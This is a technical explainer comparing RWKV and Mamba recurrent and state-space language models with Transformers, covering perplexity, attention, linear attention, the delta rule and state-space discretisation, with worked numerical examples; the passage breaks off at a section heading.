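# Recurrent and state-space language models (RWKV, Mamba) compared with Transformers by perplexity across model sizes

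## What is being compared, and what does perplexity measure?

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to every possible next piece of a text. Almost all large language models are Transformers, a design that Vaswani and colleagues introduced in 2017 for machine translation. A Transformer keeps a record of everything it has read and searches that record at each step, using an operation called attention. Recurrent neural networks, an older design, read from left to right and update a memory of fixed size, so a long text takes up no more memory than a short one.

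RWKV and Mamba are two recent families of recurrent model. Peng, Alcaide and colleagues (2023), in *RWKV*, trained models of up to 14 billion parameters and found that they performed about as well as Transformers of similar size. Gu and Dao, in *Mamba* (2023), reported a 3-billion-parameter model that matched Transformers twice as large. They describe the two designs as differing in how they compress earlier text. Attention does not compress it, which makes attention effective but computationally demanding. A recurrent model needs less computation because its memory is finite, but its performance is limited by what it keeps in that memory. Some developers now combine recurrent layers with some attention layers in hybrid models, among which Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Olmo Hybrid*, list Nvidia's Nemotron-H and Alibaba's Qwen3-Next.

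Comparisons between these designs usually start from perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text that it did not see in training.

### Tokens, loss and perplexity

Language models work on tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed list called the vocabulary. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) used a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Its collection of web pages contained 16.2 billion words, which became 22.9 billion tokens, or about 1.4 tokens per word. At each position in a text, the model gives every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. Training adjusts the numbers inside the model, called parameters, so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability.

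The loss, L, is the average of the negative natural logarithm of those probabilities. For a text of n tokens,

L = −(1/n) × [ln p_1 + ln p_2 + … + ln p_n],

where p_t is the probability that the model gave to the actual token at position t. The unit is the nat. Perplexity is e^L, and lower is better for both.

If a model gives the three tokens of a short text probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.02, the negative natural logarithms are 0.69, 2.30 and 3.91, their average is 2.30, and the perplexity is 10. A model that gave equal probability to ten tokens, including the correct one, at every position would get the same score, which is the usual way to picture perplexity. A model that spread its probability evenly over the whole vocabulary used by Kaplan and colleagues would have a perplexity of 50,257, the size of the vocabulary, and a loss of 10.8 nats.

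In *Mamba-3*, Lahoti, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a Transformer with 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of educational web pages and measured a perplexity of 10.51. The natural logarithm of 10.51 is 2.352, so the loss is 2.352 nats per token. Dividing by ln 2 converts this to 3.39 bits per token.

The basic version of Mamba-3, a recurrent model of the same size, reached a perplexity of 10.35, or a loss of 2.337 nats. Its loss is 0.015 nats lower than the Transformer's, and its perplexity is 1.5 percent lower. These figures agree because the ratio of two perplexities is e raised to the difference in loss, and for a small difference d, e^d is nearly 1 + d. This approximation fails for large differences. The same study's smallest Transformer, with 180 million parameters, had a perplexity of 16.89. Going from 16.89 to 10.51 lowers the loss by 0.474 nats but the perplexity by only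 38 percent.

A 1.5 percent drop in perplexity, or about 0.015 nats, is a real but modest gain. Lahoti and colleagues' Transformer improved from 11.42 to 10.51, or 0.083 nats, between 880 million and 1.5 billion parameters. If the loss falls by the same amount for each equal percentage increase in size over that range, an improvement of 0.015 nats would take roughly a tenth more parameters.

The average also doesn't show how a model's errors are spread across tokens. Suppose two models are identical except that, on one token in a hundred, the second gives the right answer a probability 4.5 times lower. Its loss on those tokens is 1.5 nats higher, so its average loss is 0.015 nats higher, the same gap as before. A small difference in perplexity may therefore reflect either a slight weakness everywhere or a severe one on a few tokens.

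Perplexity also depends on the test text and on the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Longer tokens are harder to predict, but there are fewer of them. The figure 10.51 can therefore be compared only with figures for the same text and the same tokenizer. Results from different tokenizers can be compared after converting them to bits per byte, which divides the total loss by the number of bytes in the text.

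### Parameters, training compute and scaling laws

A fair comparison holds size and training effort equal, and the usual measure of effort is the number of arithmetic operations. Kaplan and colleagues count it as follows. When a token passes through the model, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, so a model with N parameters spends about 2N operations per token. Learning requires a second pass backwards through the model, which costs about twice as much. The total is 6N per token, and for D training tokens

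C ≈ 6 × N × D.

Lahoti and colleagues' largest models, with 1.5 billion parameters and trained on 100 billion tokens, thus took about 9 × 10^20 operations each to train. Peng and colleagues found that the same formula holds for RWKV, so both kinds of model can be placed on the same compute axis.

The formula 6ND leaves out the compute that attention uses to compare tokens with one another. Kaplan and colleagues estimate the ratio of this compute to the rest as the text length divided by twelve times the model's width, which is the length of the vector that represents each token. At a width of 2,048, these comparisons add about 8 percent for texts of 2,048 tokens, but for texts of 32,768 tokens they take a third more compute than everything else together. A Transformer and a recurrent or state-space model with equal values of 6ND have therefore used nearly equal compute if the texts were short,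 but the Transformer has used more if they were long.

Studies define N in two ways, and *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) examines the difference. Kaplan and colleagues excluded the embeddings, the tables that turn tokens into vectors, whereas DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla study counted all parameters. The choice matters mainly for small models. In Peng and colleagues' smallest RWKV model, the input and output tables hold 77 million of the 169 million parameters, or about 46 percent, compared with less than 4 percent in their 14-billion-parameter model.

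A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts the loss from N, D or C. Kaplan and colleagues found that the loss of Transformers follows a power law in which each doubling of the parameters multiplies the loss by about 0.95, as long as data is not the bottleneck. Researchers can use such a curve to estimate how well a large model will perform before training it. They can also compare how designs improve with size, which matters because one design's advantage at 100 million parameters may grow or disappear by 7 billion.

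### How attention works

A Transformer is a stack of layers, and each layer receives one vector x_t for each token t. In an attention layer, three learned matrices turn x_t into a query vector q_t, a key vector k_t and a value vector v_t. The query represents the information sought for the current token, the key is what queries are matched against, and the value is the information a token contributes when its key matches. Irie and Gershman (2025), in *Fast weight programming and linear transformers*, divide the rest of the attention computation into three steps.

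1. Compare. The layer takes the dot product of the current query with the key of every token up to and including the current one. This gives a score k_i^T q_t for each token i, where the raised T turns a column vector into a row.
2. Sharpen. The softmax function raises e to the power of each score and divides by the sum, which turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one.
3. Average. The output y_t is the average of all the values v_i, with those weights.

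For example, scores of 4, 1 and 0 become rounded weights of 0.94, 0.05 and 0.02. The best match has four times the score of the second but gets about twenty times the weight. Each layer runs many of these operations, called heads, in parallel, each with its own queries, keys and values.

Attention compares each token with itself and every earlier token, so a text of n tokens needs n(n + 1)/2 comparisons per head, which is about 2.1 million for 2,048 tokens and 537 million for 32,768. Attention is called quadratic because a text 16 times as long needs about 256 times as many comparisons. In training, the hardware can make all of them at once because the whole text is known in advance, and a mask excludes comparisons with later tokens.

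Generating text is different, because each new token depends on the one before. The keys and values of earlier tokens do not change, so the model stores them in a KV cache instead of recomputing them. Each new token adds one key and one value per head in every layer, and every later token attends to all of them.

Lahoti and colleagues timed Mamba-3 against Llama-3.2-1B, a Transformer from Meta. At 512 tokens, the two models took about the same time to read a prompt and generate text. At 16,384 tokens, the Transformer took about seven times as long as Mamba-3. The Transformer, which reads a prompt in parallel, was still faster at reading at that length, so its extra time came from generating text.

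### Attention without the softmax

Recurrent models of the present generation are closer relatives of attention than their name suggests. To see the connection, leave out the sharpening step and use the raw scores as weights:

y_t = v_1 (k_1^T q_t) + v_2 (k_2^T q_t) + … + v_t (k_t^T q_t).

The query q_t now stands at the right of every term, so one can take it outside a bracket:

y_t = (v_1 k_1^T + v_2 k_2^T + … + v_t k_t^T) q_t.

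Each product v_i k_i^T is a matrix whose size does not depend on the length of the text, and so is their sum. Call the sum S_t, the state. When a new token arrives, the sum gains one term:

S_t = S_(t−1) + v_t k_t^T, with output y_t = S_t q_t.

This is linear attention in its simplest form. The layer no longer needs the old keys and values, because S_t holds everything it will use from them, and each token takes the same amount of work however long the text is. *Transformers are RNNs* (Katharopoulos, Vyas and colleagues, 2020) introduced linear attention in a slightly richer version, which passes keys and queries through a function that makes them positive and divides the output by a running total so that the weights still add up to one. Later models mostly dropped the division, and Irie and Gershman report that it has proved unnecessary.

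Linear attention can't reproduce the softmax exactly because, as Katharopoulos and colleagues point out, the keys and queries would have to be infinitely long vectors. It is therefore a different operation, and it loses something that softmax attention has.

A small example shows what linear attention gives up. Let the keys have two dimensions, with k_1 = (1, 0) and k_2 = (0, 1), so that their dot product is zero. After two tokens, a query equal to k_1 returns exactly v_1. Now add a third token with k_3 = (0.6, 0.8). In two dimensions, no third key can be at right angles to both of the others, and the same query now returns v_1 + 0.6 v_3. A longer query would not help, because it would scale both terms equally. It would help under softmax, where a query ten times as long gives scores of 10, 0 and 6, and v_1 gets 98 percent of the weight.

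In *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers*, Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021) turned this into a general limit. At most d keys of d dimensions can be at right angles to each other, so a purely additive state can hold at most d associations without mixing them up. They tested this with 64-dimensional keys by giving each model a list of random key-value pairs and then having it return the value for one of the keys. Linear attention began to make errors at about 60 pairs. Softmax attention did better than every linear variant, though it too had trouble converging beyond 500 pairs.

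The same weakness appears in perplexity. Schlag and colleagues tested their models on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, with the text cut into segments of 384 tokens. Their Transformer with about 90 million parameters scored 29.6 and the additive linear model 33.0, a gap of 0.11 nats. When they carried the state over from one segment to the next, the additive model's perplexity rose above 260, because old associations accumulated and were never removed.

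They addressed this with the delta rule, which replaces the value stored under a key instead of adding to it. This lowered perplexity on separate segments to 31.5, and the model no longer broke down when the state carried over between segments. Another remedy is decay, which multiplies the old state by a factor below one at each step. Much of the progress since then has been in how to choose what to erase and what to keep. Mamba's selectivity makes that choice depend on the current token.

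### How much memory is at stake

Merrill and colleagues give figures for single layers, based on Olmo 3, a 7-billion-parameter Transformer from the Allen Institute for AI. The recurrent layer in their comparison is Gated DeltaNet, which combines the delta rule with decay. Every stored number takes 16 bits.

| Layer, after 32,768 tokens | Numbers stored | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Full multi-head attention, 32 heads | 268.4 million | 512 MiB |
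| Grouped-query attention, 8 sets of keys and values | 67.1 million | 128 MiB |
| Grouped-query attention over the last 4,096 tokens only | 8.39 million | 16 MiB |
| Gated DeltaNet, 30 heads | 0.55 million | 1.05 MiB |

In the attention layer, each of 32 heads stores a 128-number key and a 128-number value for every token. That makes 8,192 numbers per token, or 268 million for 32,768 tokens. In the Gated DeltaNet layer, each of 30 heads stores one 192-by-96 matrix, regardless of length. At 32,768 tokens, the attention layer stores 485 times as many numbers. At twice that length, it would need 1,024 MiB, while the Gated DeltaNet layer would still need 1.05 MiB.

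The ratio of 485 somewhat overstates the recurrent layer's advantage, because Transformer designers can shrink the cache. Grouped-query attention, in which several heads share one set of keys and values, cuts the ratio to 121. Also limiting attention to the last 4,096 tokens cuts it to 15, but the layer then loses direct access to anything earlier. Still, a full attention layer holds more than the Gated DeltaNet layer from the 68th token onward.

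Schlag and colleagues' limit gives a sense of how much capacity a model gives up for the saving. With keys of 96 dimensions, a Gated DeltaNet head can store at most 96 associations without any interference, or 2,880 across the layer's 30 heads, while the text has 32,768 tokens. A model need not remember every token, and a little interference may do no harm, but it has to keep some information at the expense of the rest.

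### Why the new recurrent models are quick to train

Recurrent networks need only a fixed amount of memory, but Transformers displaced them largely because Transformers train faster. The best-known older recurrent design is the long short-term memory network, or LSTM (Hochreiter and Schmidhuber, 1997). At each step, an LSTM combines the new token with its previous output, passes the result through a non-linear function, and uses that to decide what to keep. Each step must wait for the one before it, so a text of 2,048 tokens requires 2,048 small computations in a row, even though graphics processors are built to do thousands at once.

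Martin and Cundy (2017), in *Parallelizing Linear Recurrent Neural Nets Over Sequence Length*, showed that the obstacle is the non-linear function and not recurrence as such. Suppose that each step only multiplies the old state by something and adds something, where both depend on the current token but not on the state:

h_t = A_t h_(t−1) + b_t.

Put two such steps together and the result is

h_2 = (A_2 A_1) h_0 + (A_2 b_1 + b_2),

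which again multiplies the old state by something and adds something. Two steps have merged into one of the same kind, and nobody needed to know h_0 to merge them. So the hardware can merge steps 1 and 2 while it merges steps 3 and 4, then merge the results, and so on. The name for this procedure is a parallel scan. *Advancing Regular Language Reasoning in Linear Recurrent Neural Networks* (2023) works through a case in which three consecutive steps take two rounds, and in general n steps take about log2 n. For 2,048 tokens that is 11 rounds. The update of linear attention is the simplest case, in which the old state is multiplied by one.

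Merging two steps means multiplying A_2 by A_1, which for full matrices can take more time than the parallelism saves. Martin and Cundy therefore used only diagonal matrices, which scale each entry of the state separately. Their scan ran up to 40 times as fast as the step-by-step method on sequences of length 65,536, but was far slower on sequences of length 16, where the overhead outweighs the time saved. Whole networks trained up to 9 times as fast.

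Irie and Gershman describe the compromise that models with a matrix state now use in practice. The model cuts the text into chunks. Within each chunk it computes the outputs as attention does, with all comparisons at once, and it passes the state S only from one chunk to the next. With chunks of 64 tokens, a text of 2,048 tokens needs 32 sequential steps and about 67,000 comparisons per head, compared with 2.1 million comparisons for full attention. The work inside each chunk consists of large matrix multiplications, which graphics processors do best.

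When updates must be linear, a layer's next state can no longer depend non-linearly on its current state. Martin and Cundy note that stacking layers with non-linear functions between them recovers part of what the LSTM could do, but Irie and Gershman stress that the simplest linear recurrences still cannot perform some computations.

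## How does RWKV process text?

Every version of RWKV updates its state linearly, so that training can run in parallel. The versions differ mainly in what they multiply the old state by.

Bo Peng, who publishes as BlinkDL, released the first version of RWKV in August 2021, according to the project's wiki. The project warns that an AI wrote this history. Peng and colleagues published the first RWKV paper in 2023, describing the fourth version, RWKV-4. The name comes from four quantities in the model: receptance, weight decay, key and value.

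Like a Transformer, RWKV-4 is a stack of blocks, each with two parts. Time mixing replaces attention and carries information across the text. Channel mixing replaces the feed-forward network, the part of a Transformer block that works on each token separately.

### Inside an RWKV-4 block

Both parts begin with token shift, which blends the vector of the current token with that of the token before it. For the receptance,

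r_t = W_r (μ_r ⊙ x_t + (1 − μ_r) ⊙ x_(t−1)),

where ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The key k_t and the value v_t have the same form, each with its own matrix W and its own mixing vector μ. Training sets the entries of μ, and they stay the same for every text. Where an entry is 0.7, that position in the vector (called a channel) takes 70 percent from the current token and 30 percent from the previous one. The key for "York" can therefore already contain a trace of "New" before the long-term memory comes into play.

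That memory is the WKV, a weighted average of the values so far. RWKV-4 computes it separately in each channel, so k_i, v_i, w and u below are single numbers:

wkv_t = [Σ_(i<t) w^(t−1−i) e^(k_i) v_i + e^(u+k_t) v_t] / [Σ_(i<t) w^(t−1−i) e^(k_i) + e^(u+k_t)].

The weight of an earlier token is e^(k_i), which depends on the token itself, multiplied by a decay factor w between 0 and 1 for each further step into the past. (The 2023 paper writes this factor as e^(−w).) The current token has no decay and gets a bonus u instead, which lets a channel attend to it even if w is so close to zero that the channel keeps almost nothing.

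Written this way, the formula goes back over the whole text at each step. The same result comes from a recurrence that stores only the numerator n_t and the denominator d_t:

n_t = w n_(t−1) + e^(k_t) v_t,

d_t = w d_(t−1) + e^(k_t),

wkv_t = (n_(t−1) + e^(u+k_t) v_t) / (d_(t−1) + e^(u+k_t)).

For example, a channel might have w = 0.5 and a bonus that doubles the current token's weight, so e^u = 2. Three tokens have values 10, 4 and 1 and weights e^(k_i) of 8, 1 and 1. After the first token, n = 80 and d = 8. After the second, n = 0.5 × 80 + 4 = 44 and d = 0.5 × 8 + 1 = 5. At the third, the output is (44 + 2) / (5 + 2), or about 6.6. The first token still has four sevenths of the total weight because its key was large.

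This differs from attention in an important way. In attention, the current token's query decides which earlier tokens count. In RWKV-4, an earlier token's weight depends on its own key and on its distance, and nothing in the current token can single it out. The receptance acts only afterwards, as a gate. The sigmoid function σ squeezes it to between 0 and 1, and the layer's output is

o_t = W_o (σ(r_t) ⊙ wkv_t).

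The current token can thus turn a channel up or down, but it cannot choose among the things that the channel has averaged together.

How long a channel retains information depends on its decay factor. A factor of 0.9 halves an old contribution in about 7 tokens, and a factor of 0.999 in about 693. In their 169-million-parameter model, Peng and colleagues found many factors near zero in the first layer, which suits processing neighbouring words, and several close or equal to one in the last layers, which can carry information through the whole text. Part of this pattern came from initialisation, because they gave the decays a similar shape before training to speed it up.

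Channel mixing uses token shift again but has no other memory:

o'_t = σ(r'_t) ⊙ (W'_v max(k'_t, 0)²).

In channel mixing, the key k'_t is four times as wide as the model. The layer sets the key's negative entries to zero and squares the rest. The matrix W'_v then projects the result back to the model's width, and a second receptance gates it. Channel mixing has most of the parameters, about 9D² per layer in a model of width D, compared with about 4D² for time mixing.

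RWKV-4 trains quickly even without the parallel scan. The matrix multiplications that produce the keys, values and receptances use only the current and previous inputs, so the hardware can do them for all tokens at once. Only the WKV recurrence runs token by token. It takes a few operations per channel, whereas the matrix multiplications take thousands. A custom program for graphics processors runs the recurrence for all channels in parallel.

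The drawback is a very small memory. RWKV-4's state holds five vectors of length D in each of its L layers, or 5DL numbers in total. Two of the vectors are for token shift, and the others are the numerator, the denominator, and a helper that prevents numerical overflow. A Transformer of the same shape with full multi-head attention adds 2DL numbers to its KV cache for every token, so RWKV-4's whole state is as large as the cache for two and a half tokens.

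Peng and colleagues acknowledged that this could hurt the recall of small details in long texts. They also found RWKV-4 unusually sensitive to the order of a prompt. On one task, rearranging a prompt written for GPT models raised the F1 score, a measure of accuracy, from 44.2 to 74.8 percent. Because RWKV-4 can retain only some of the text it processes, putting the question before the material helps it retain the relevant details.

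### A larger state, then a decay that responds to the text

Peng, Goldstein and colleagues (2024), in *Eagle and Finch*, presented the next two versions together. RWKV-5, or Eagle, addressed the size of the memory. It splits the channels into heads of 64 and gives each head a 64-by-64 matrix as its state, in the manner of linear attention:

S_t = S_(t−1) diag(w) + v_t k_t^T,

y_t = (S_(t−1) + v_t (u ⊙ k_t)^T) r_t.

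Here diag(w) is a matrix with the decay factors on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Each column of the state corresponds to one channel of the key, and diag(w) shrinks each column by its own factor. The bonus u again applies only to the current token.

The receptance r_t now multiplies the state directly, so it acts as a query, and the current token can retrieve what is stored under a particular key. The formula no longer has a denominator, and a normalisation step keeps each head's output at a standard size. A separate gate now controls the output, as the receptance did before. The full state grows from 5DL to 66DL numbers, about 13 times as many, which equals the size of the cache for 33 tokens in a Transformer of the same shape.

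With token shift, the key can carry the previous token while the value carries the current one, so that the state stores what followed each token. When the same token appears again, the receptance can retrieve the token that followed it earlier. Peng and colleagues point out that a single layer can do this, which lets the model continue a repeated phrase.

In RWKV-5 the decay factors are still constants. A channel that forgets half its content in ten tokens does so in the middle of an important definition as well as at the end of a document. RWKV-6, or Finch, computes them from the input:

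S_t = S_(t−1) diag(w_t) + v_t k_t^T.

The only change to the formula is the subscript on w, which shows that w now varies by token. Each channel can therefore keep its content through irrelevant text and drop it when the topic changes. To limit parameters and computation, the model computes w from a learned vector plus a correction from two thin matrices, of sizes D × 64 and 64 × D. At a width D of 2,048, the two matrices together have 262,144 parameters, a sixteenth as many as a full D × D matrix. RWKV-6 makes token shift depend on the input in the same way.

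The project once presented fixed decay as the reason RWKV could train in parallel. According to Ecosyste.ms' *rwkv-lm*, a copy of the project's description of its code, a model can forget information faster by moving it from a slow channel to a fast one. RWKV-6 shows that decay did not have to be fixed for parallel training, since Martin and Cundy's condition rules out only decay that depends on the state.

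### Replacing a stored value

Whatever factors are chosen, decay shrinks whole channels, but a fact in the state is usually spread over several channels that it shares with other facts. Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *RWKV-7 "Goose" with Expressive Dynamic State Evolution*, call decay a blunt tool because it cannot remove only the value stored under one key. The delta rule can remove that value alone.

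The rule treats the state as a small model that learns while it reads. Its task is to return v_t when it receives k_t, and its error on that task is

ℓ(S) = ½ ‖S k_t − v_t‖².

Gradient descent reduces an error by moving a little way against its slope. The slope of ℓ with respect to S is (S k_t − v_t) k_t^T, so one step of size a_t gives

S_t = S_(t−1) − a_t (S_(t−1) k_t − v_t) k_t^T.

The layer looks up what the state now returns for the key, compares it with the new value, and writes in the difference. Multiplying out gives the usual form,

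S_t = S_(t−1) (I − a_t k_t k_t^T) + a_t v_t k_t^T,

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector as it is. If the key has length one, the state afterwards returns (1 − a_t) times the old answer plus a_t times the new value. With a_t = 1 the replacement is complete, and with a_t = 0 nothing changes. This learning happens at every token, in ordinary use, and leaves the model's parameters alone.

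Suppose that in a text, Anna lives in Rome and Ben in Oslo, and Anna later moves to Lima. Let Anna's key be (1, 0) and Ben's (0, 1), and let the values be (4, 2) for Rome, (6, 8) for Oslo and (1, 5) for Lima. After the first two facts, the first column of the state is Rome's value and the second is Oslo's. The third fact pairs Anna's key with Lima's value. In the comparison below, the decay is 0.5 in both channels and applies only at this third step, and the delta rule uses a_t = 1.

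| Update | Answer for Anna | Answer for Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Plain addition | (5, 7) | (6, 8) |
| Decay, then addition | (3, 6) | (3, 4) |
| Delta rule | (1, 5) | (6, 8) |
| Correct answer | (1, 5) | (6, 8) |

Addition returns the sum of Rome and Lima, which is neither city. Decay halves Rome's share of the answer but also halves Oslo, although the text contained nothing new about Oslo. The delta rule reads (4, 2) from the state, computes the difference (−3, 3) and adds it to the first column only.

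RWKV-6 could also get this example right by setting the decay factor to 0 in the first channel and 1 in the second, but only because each key has its own channel. If the keys are instead (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6), which are still at right angles, both channels hold part of each fact. To erase Rome completely, RWKV-6 would then have to set both decay factors to 0, which would erase Oslo too. The delta rule still gives the correct answers with these keys.

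Overlapping keys still interfere with each other. If Ben's key had a dot product of 0.6 with Anna's, the update would shift Ben's answer by 0.6 × (−3, 3).

### DeltaNet, Gated DeltaNet and RWKV-7

Three designs apply the delta rule, each more flexibly than the last. Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber proposed DeltaNet in 2021. Gated DeltaNet adds a decay factor w_t for each head, and RWKV-7 gives every channel its own settings.

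| Design | Update | Decay | Amount replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeltaNet | S_t = S_(t−1) (I − a_t k_t k_t^T) + a_t v_t k_t^T | None | One number per head |
| Gated DeltaNet | S_t = w_t S_(t−1) (I − a_t k_t k_t^T) + a_t v_t k_t^T | One number per head | One number per head |
| RWKV-7 | S_t = S_(t−1) (diag(w_t) − κ_t (a_t ⊙ κ_t)^T) + v_t m_t^T | One number per channel | One number per channel |

Kimi Delta Attention is Gated DeltaNet with a separate decay factor for each key channel. Moonshot AI introduced it in 2025 in its Kimi Linear model.

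Decay is still useful alongside the delta rule because each delta step erases only what is stored under one key. After a change of topic, DeltaNet would need dozens of steps to clear the state of a head with 64-dimensional keys, while Gated DeltaNet can clear it in one step by setting w_t near zero.

RWKV-7 also uses different keys for removing and writing information. To get the removal key κ_t, it multiplies each channel of the ordinary key by a learned factor, then normalizes the vector to length one. To get the writing key m_t, it multiplies each channel of the ordinary key by a number between a_t and 1, and a learned parameter sets where in that range the number falls. A layer can therefore add more or less than it removes. If all channels share one decay and one replacement rate and the two keys are the same, the update matches Gated DeltaNet's except for scaling.

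Peng and colleagues restrict RWKV-7's decay factors to between about 0.545 and 1 because this made training more stable. Decay alone therefore cannot erase a channel in one step, so abrupt deletion requires the removal key. Scaling the writing key also keeps the entries of the state small. Their range is generally stable in RWKV-7, whereas they could grow into the thousands in RWKV-6. For speed, RWKV-7 returns to fixed token shift and drops the gate from channel mixing.

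The matrix that multiplies the old state is no longer diagonal, which would normally make a parallel scan require much more computation. But it is a diagonal matrix plus the product of two vectors, so a program can compute the product of a long chain of such matrices from the vectors, without multiplying full matrices. Other researchers developed a method for doing this for DeltaNet in 2024, and Peng and colleagues extended it to RWKV-7's update. A non-diagonal matrix can also move content from one channel to another, which lets RWKV-7 track changing situations.

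### The models released so far

The RWKV-4 models range from 169 million to 14 billion parameters and were trained on the Pile, a public collection of about 330 billion tokens. Peng and colleagues later released RWKV-5 models with up to 7.5 billion parameters and RWKV-6 models with up to 3.1 billion, trained on World v2, a multilingual dataset of 1.12 trillion tokens. Both use a new tokenizer with a vocabulary of 65,536, compared with 50,277 for the Pile models, so their perplexities are not directly comparable with those of the Pile models.

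Peng and colleagues released two series of models with the RWKV-7 paper. They trained the three Pile models, which have 0.17 to 1.47 billion parameters, from scratch to compare RWKV-7 with other designs. The four World models are larger and better trained. To save compute, the team built them by converting finished RWKV-5 and RWKV-6 checkpoints to the new format and continuing training.

| World model | Started as | Tokens before conversion | Tokens as RWKV-7 |
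|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 billion | RWKV-5 | 0.6 trillion | 1.0 trillion |
| 0.4 billion | RWKV-5 | 1.1 trillion | 2.0 trillion |
| 1.5 billion | RWKV-6 | 2.5 trillion | 3.1 trillion |
| 2.9 billion | RWKV-6 | 2.5 trillion | 3.1 trillion |

The conversion removed some components, widened the channel-mixing layers with small random weights and compressed the gate matrices. The two larger models were trained on 45 percent of their tokens under the old design, and some documents appeared two or three times. Peng and colleagues suspect that training from scratch on the same number of tokens would have given better results, which is plausible, but they did not test it. The World models show that an upgrade of this kind works, but they are weaker evidence about the RWKV-7 design itself than the Pile models are.

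Development has since moved to the G1 series, which keeps the RWKV-7 design and adds data for mathematics, code and step-by-step reasoning. The first G1 models continued training from the World models, and the one with 2.9 billion parameters trained on a further 10 trillion tokens. Larger models followed, and by April 2026 BlinkDL's *rwkv7-g1* offered sizes of 1.5, 2.9, 7.2 and 13.3 billion parameters under a licence that permits free use. HaloWang's *RWKV Weights* distributes the newest checkpoints, dated 30 September 2026, in the same four sizes for phones and computers. Their context length is 25,600 tokens, up from 8,192 in April.

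The RWKV project describes its 7.2-billion-parameter model of August 2026 as having 32 layers, each with 64 heads. Each head has a 64-by-64 state, so each layer stores 262,144 numbers, a little under half as many as the Gated DeltaNet layer in Olmo Hybrid. The project calls it a base model, but its training data included instructions, chats and reasoning as well as web pages and code. If its perplexity on web text differs from a Transformer's, the difference in data could be the reason.

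### RWKV-8 and exact matching

RWKV-8, code-named Heron, has been published as a set of ideas but not released as a finished series of models. In July 2026 the RWKV project's wiki still listed RWKV-7 as the latest version and G1 as the only series under active development. The RWKV home page likewise presented RWKV-7 in August, and the September checkpoints belong to G1.

In May 2025, the RWKV project announced DeepEmbed, a component that gives every token in the vocabulary a learned vector in each channel-mixing layer. The vector scales the layer's output or its inner values whenever that token occurs. The vectors take up a lot of space, but the model needs only one per layer at each step, so they can stay in ordinary memory or on disk. The project has tested DeepEmbed in small models that are otherwise RWKV-7. In a 0.1-billion-parameter model, the vectors increase the file size from 382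 megabytes to 2.01 gigabytes.

The other component, ROSA (RWKV Online Suffix Automaton), addresses the loss of detail in a fixed-size state. Peng described it in *RWKV-8 ROSA: Beyond Attention*. A suffix automaton is a data structure that records every sequence of symbols that has occurred in a text and can grow by one symbol at a time. ROSA first turns the model's internal vectors into discrete codes. At each step, it looks for the longest run of the latest codes that has occurred before. If the latest codes are 7, 2, 9 and the same run appeared 50,000 tokens earlier, followed by a 4, ROSA can find that run and supply the 4. According to the technical guide *ROSA Suffix Automaton*, the match is exact at any distance, which complements the compressed state of RWKV-7.

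Discrete codes are hard to train by gradient descent because each code is either chosen or not. *ROSA as Differentiable Sparse Retrieval with an Exact Suffix Automaton*, an independent implementation, keeps the automaton exact but makes the choice of codes and the ranking of matches trainable. *ROSA-Tuning* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) attaches the mechanism to existing pretrained models, where it runs on the CPU alongside attention. This tests ROSA as an addition to attention, so it does not show how an RWKV-8 model would perform.

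An RWKV model that relied on ROSA would also no longer have a fixed total memory, because ROSA's suffix automaton grows with the text, to as many as two states for every symbol read. The model would still work without attention, and the automaton could be stored in cheap memory.

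## How does Mamba process text?

Mamba's memory works much like that of RWKV-6, with a decay that depends on the current token. But while RWKV developed out of attention, Mamba developed out of state-space models, which control engineers have long used to describe systems that change continuously over time.

### From a differential equation to a recurrence

A state-space model turns an input signal x(t) into an output signal y(t) by way of a state h(t):

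h'(t) = A h(t) + B x(t),

y(t) = C h(t).

At each moment, the input and output are single numbers, and the state is a vector of N numbers. The derivative h'(t) is the rate at which the state changes. The matrix A determines how the state changes by itself, B determines how the input affects the state, and C determines how the output depends on the state. For example, if N = 1, A = −1 and B = 1, then h' = −h + x. The state then moves towards the input, and decays towards zero when the input is zero.

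Text comes in separate tokens, so the model treats each token as if it lasted for a time Δ, the step size. Turning the differential equation into a step-by-step update is called discretisation, and there are several rules for it. Euler's rule multiplies the present rate of change by Δ and adds the result to the state. *Ophiology or how the Mamba architecture works* compares this to finding an object's new position from its old position and its velocity. The zero-order hold is more exact. It assumes that the input stays constant during the step and solves the equation under that assumption:

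h_t = Ā h_(t−1) + B̄ x_t,

Ā = e^(ΔA), B̄ = (ΔA)^(−1) (e^(ΔA) − I) ΔB.

In the simple case above, Ā = e^(−Δ) and B̄ = 1 − e^(−Δ), so a longer step keeps less of the old state and takes more of the new input. A step of 0.1 keeps 90 percent of the old state and takes 10 percent of the new input, while a step of 3 keeps 5 percent and takes 95 percent.

Mamba's main forerunner is S4, which Gu, Goel and Ré (2021) presented in *Efficiently Modeling Long Sequences with Structured State Spaces*. S4 uses a third discretisation rule, which for a step of 0.1 gives the same Ā to four decimal places. Training sets Δ, A, B and C, and they then stay the same for every token of every text. Because of this, there are two ways to compute the output. One is the recurrence above. The other comes from writing the recurrence out, starting from an empty state:

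y_2 = CĀ²B̄ x_0 + CĀB̄ x_1 + CB̄ x_2.

The weight of an input depends only on how many steps ago it occurred. With Ā = 0.5 and B̄ = C = 1, the weights are 1 for the current input, 0.5 for the one before, then 0.25, and so on. Applying the same list of weights, called the kernel, at every position is a convolution, which the fast Fourier transform can compute for n tokens at once in about n log n operations. S4 is therefore trained in parallel as a convolution and generates text as a recurrence with a fixed-size state.

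The choice of A strongly affects accuracy. Gu and colleagues report that an earlier state-space model scored 60 percent on a digit-recognition test with a random A, and 98 percent with a matrix derived from a theory of how a state can best summarise its past inputs. Computing the kernel with that matrix required a lot of computation, and most of their paper is about how to reduce it. Later models mostly use a diagonal A, which makes each of the N numbers fade independently.

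S4 did very well on long signals but did not match a Transformer on text. On a test with sequences of 16,384 steps, it reached 88 percent accuracy, while every earlier model had done no better than guessing. On Wikipedia text, its perplexity was within 0.8 points of a Transformer's, the best result at the time for a model without attention.

### Why fixed parameters fail on text

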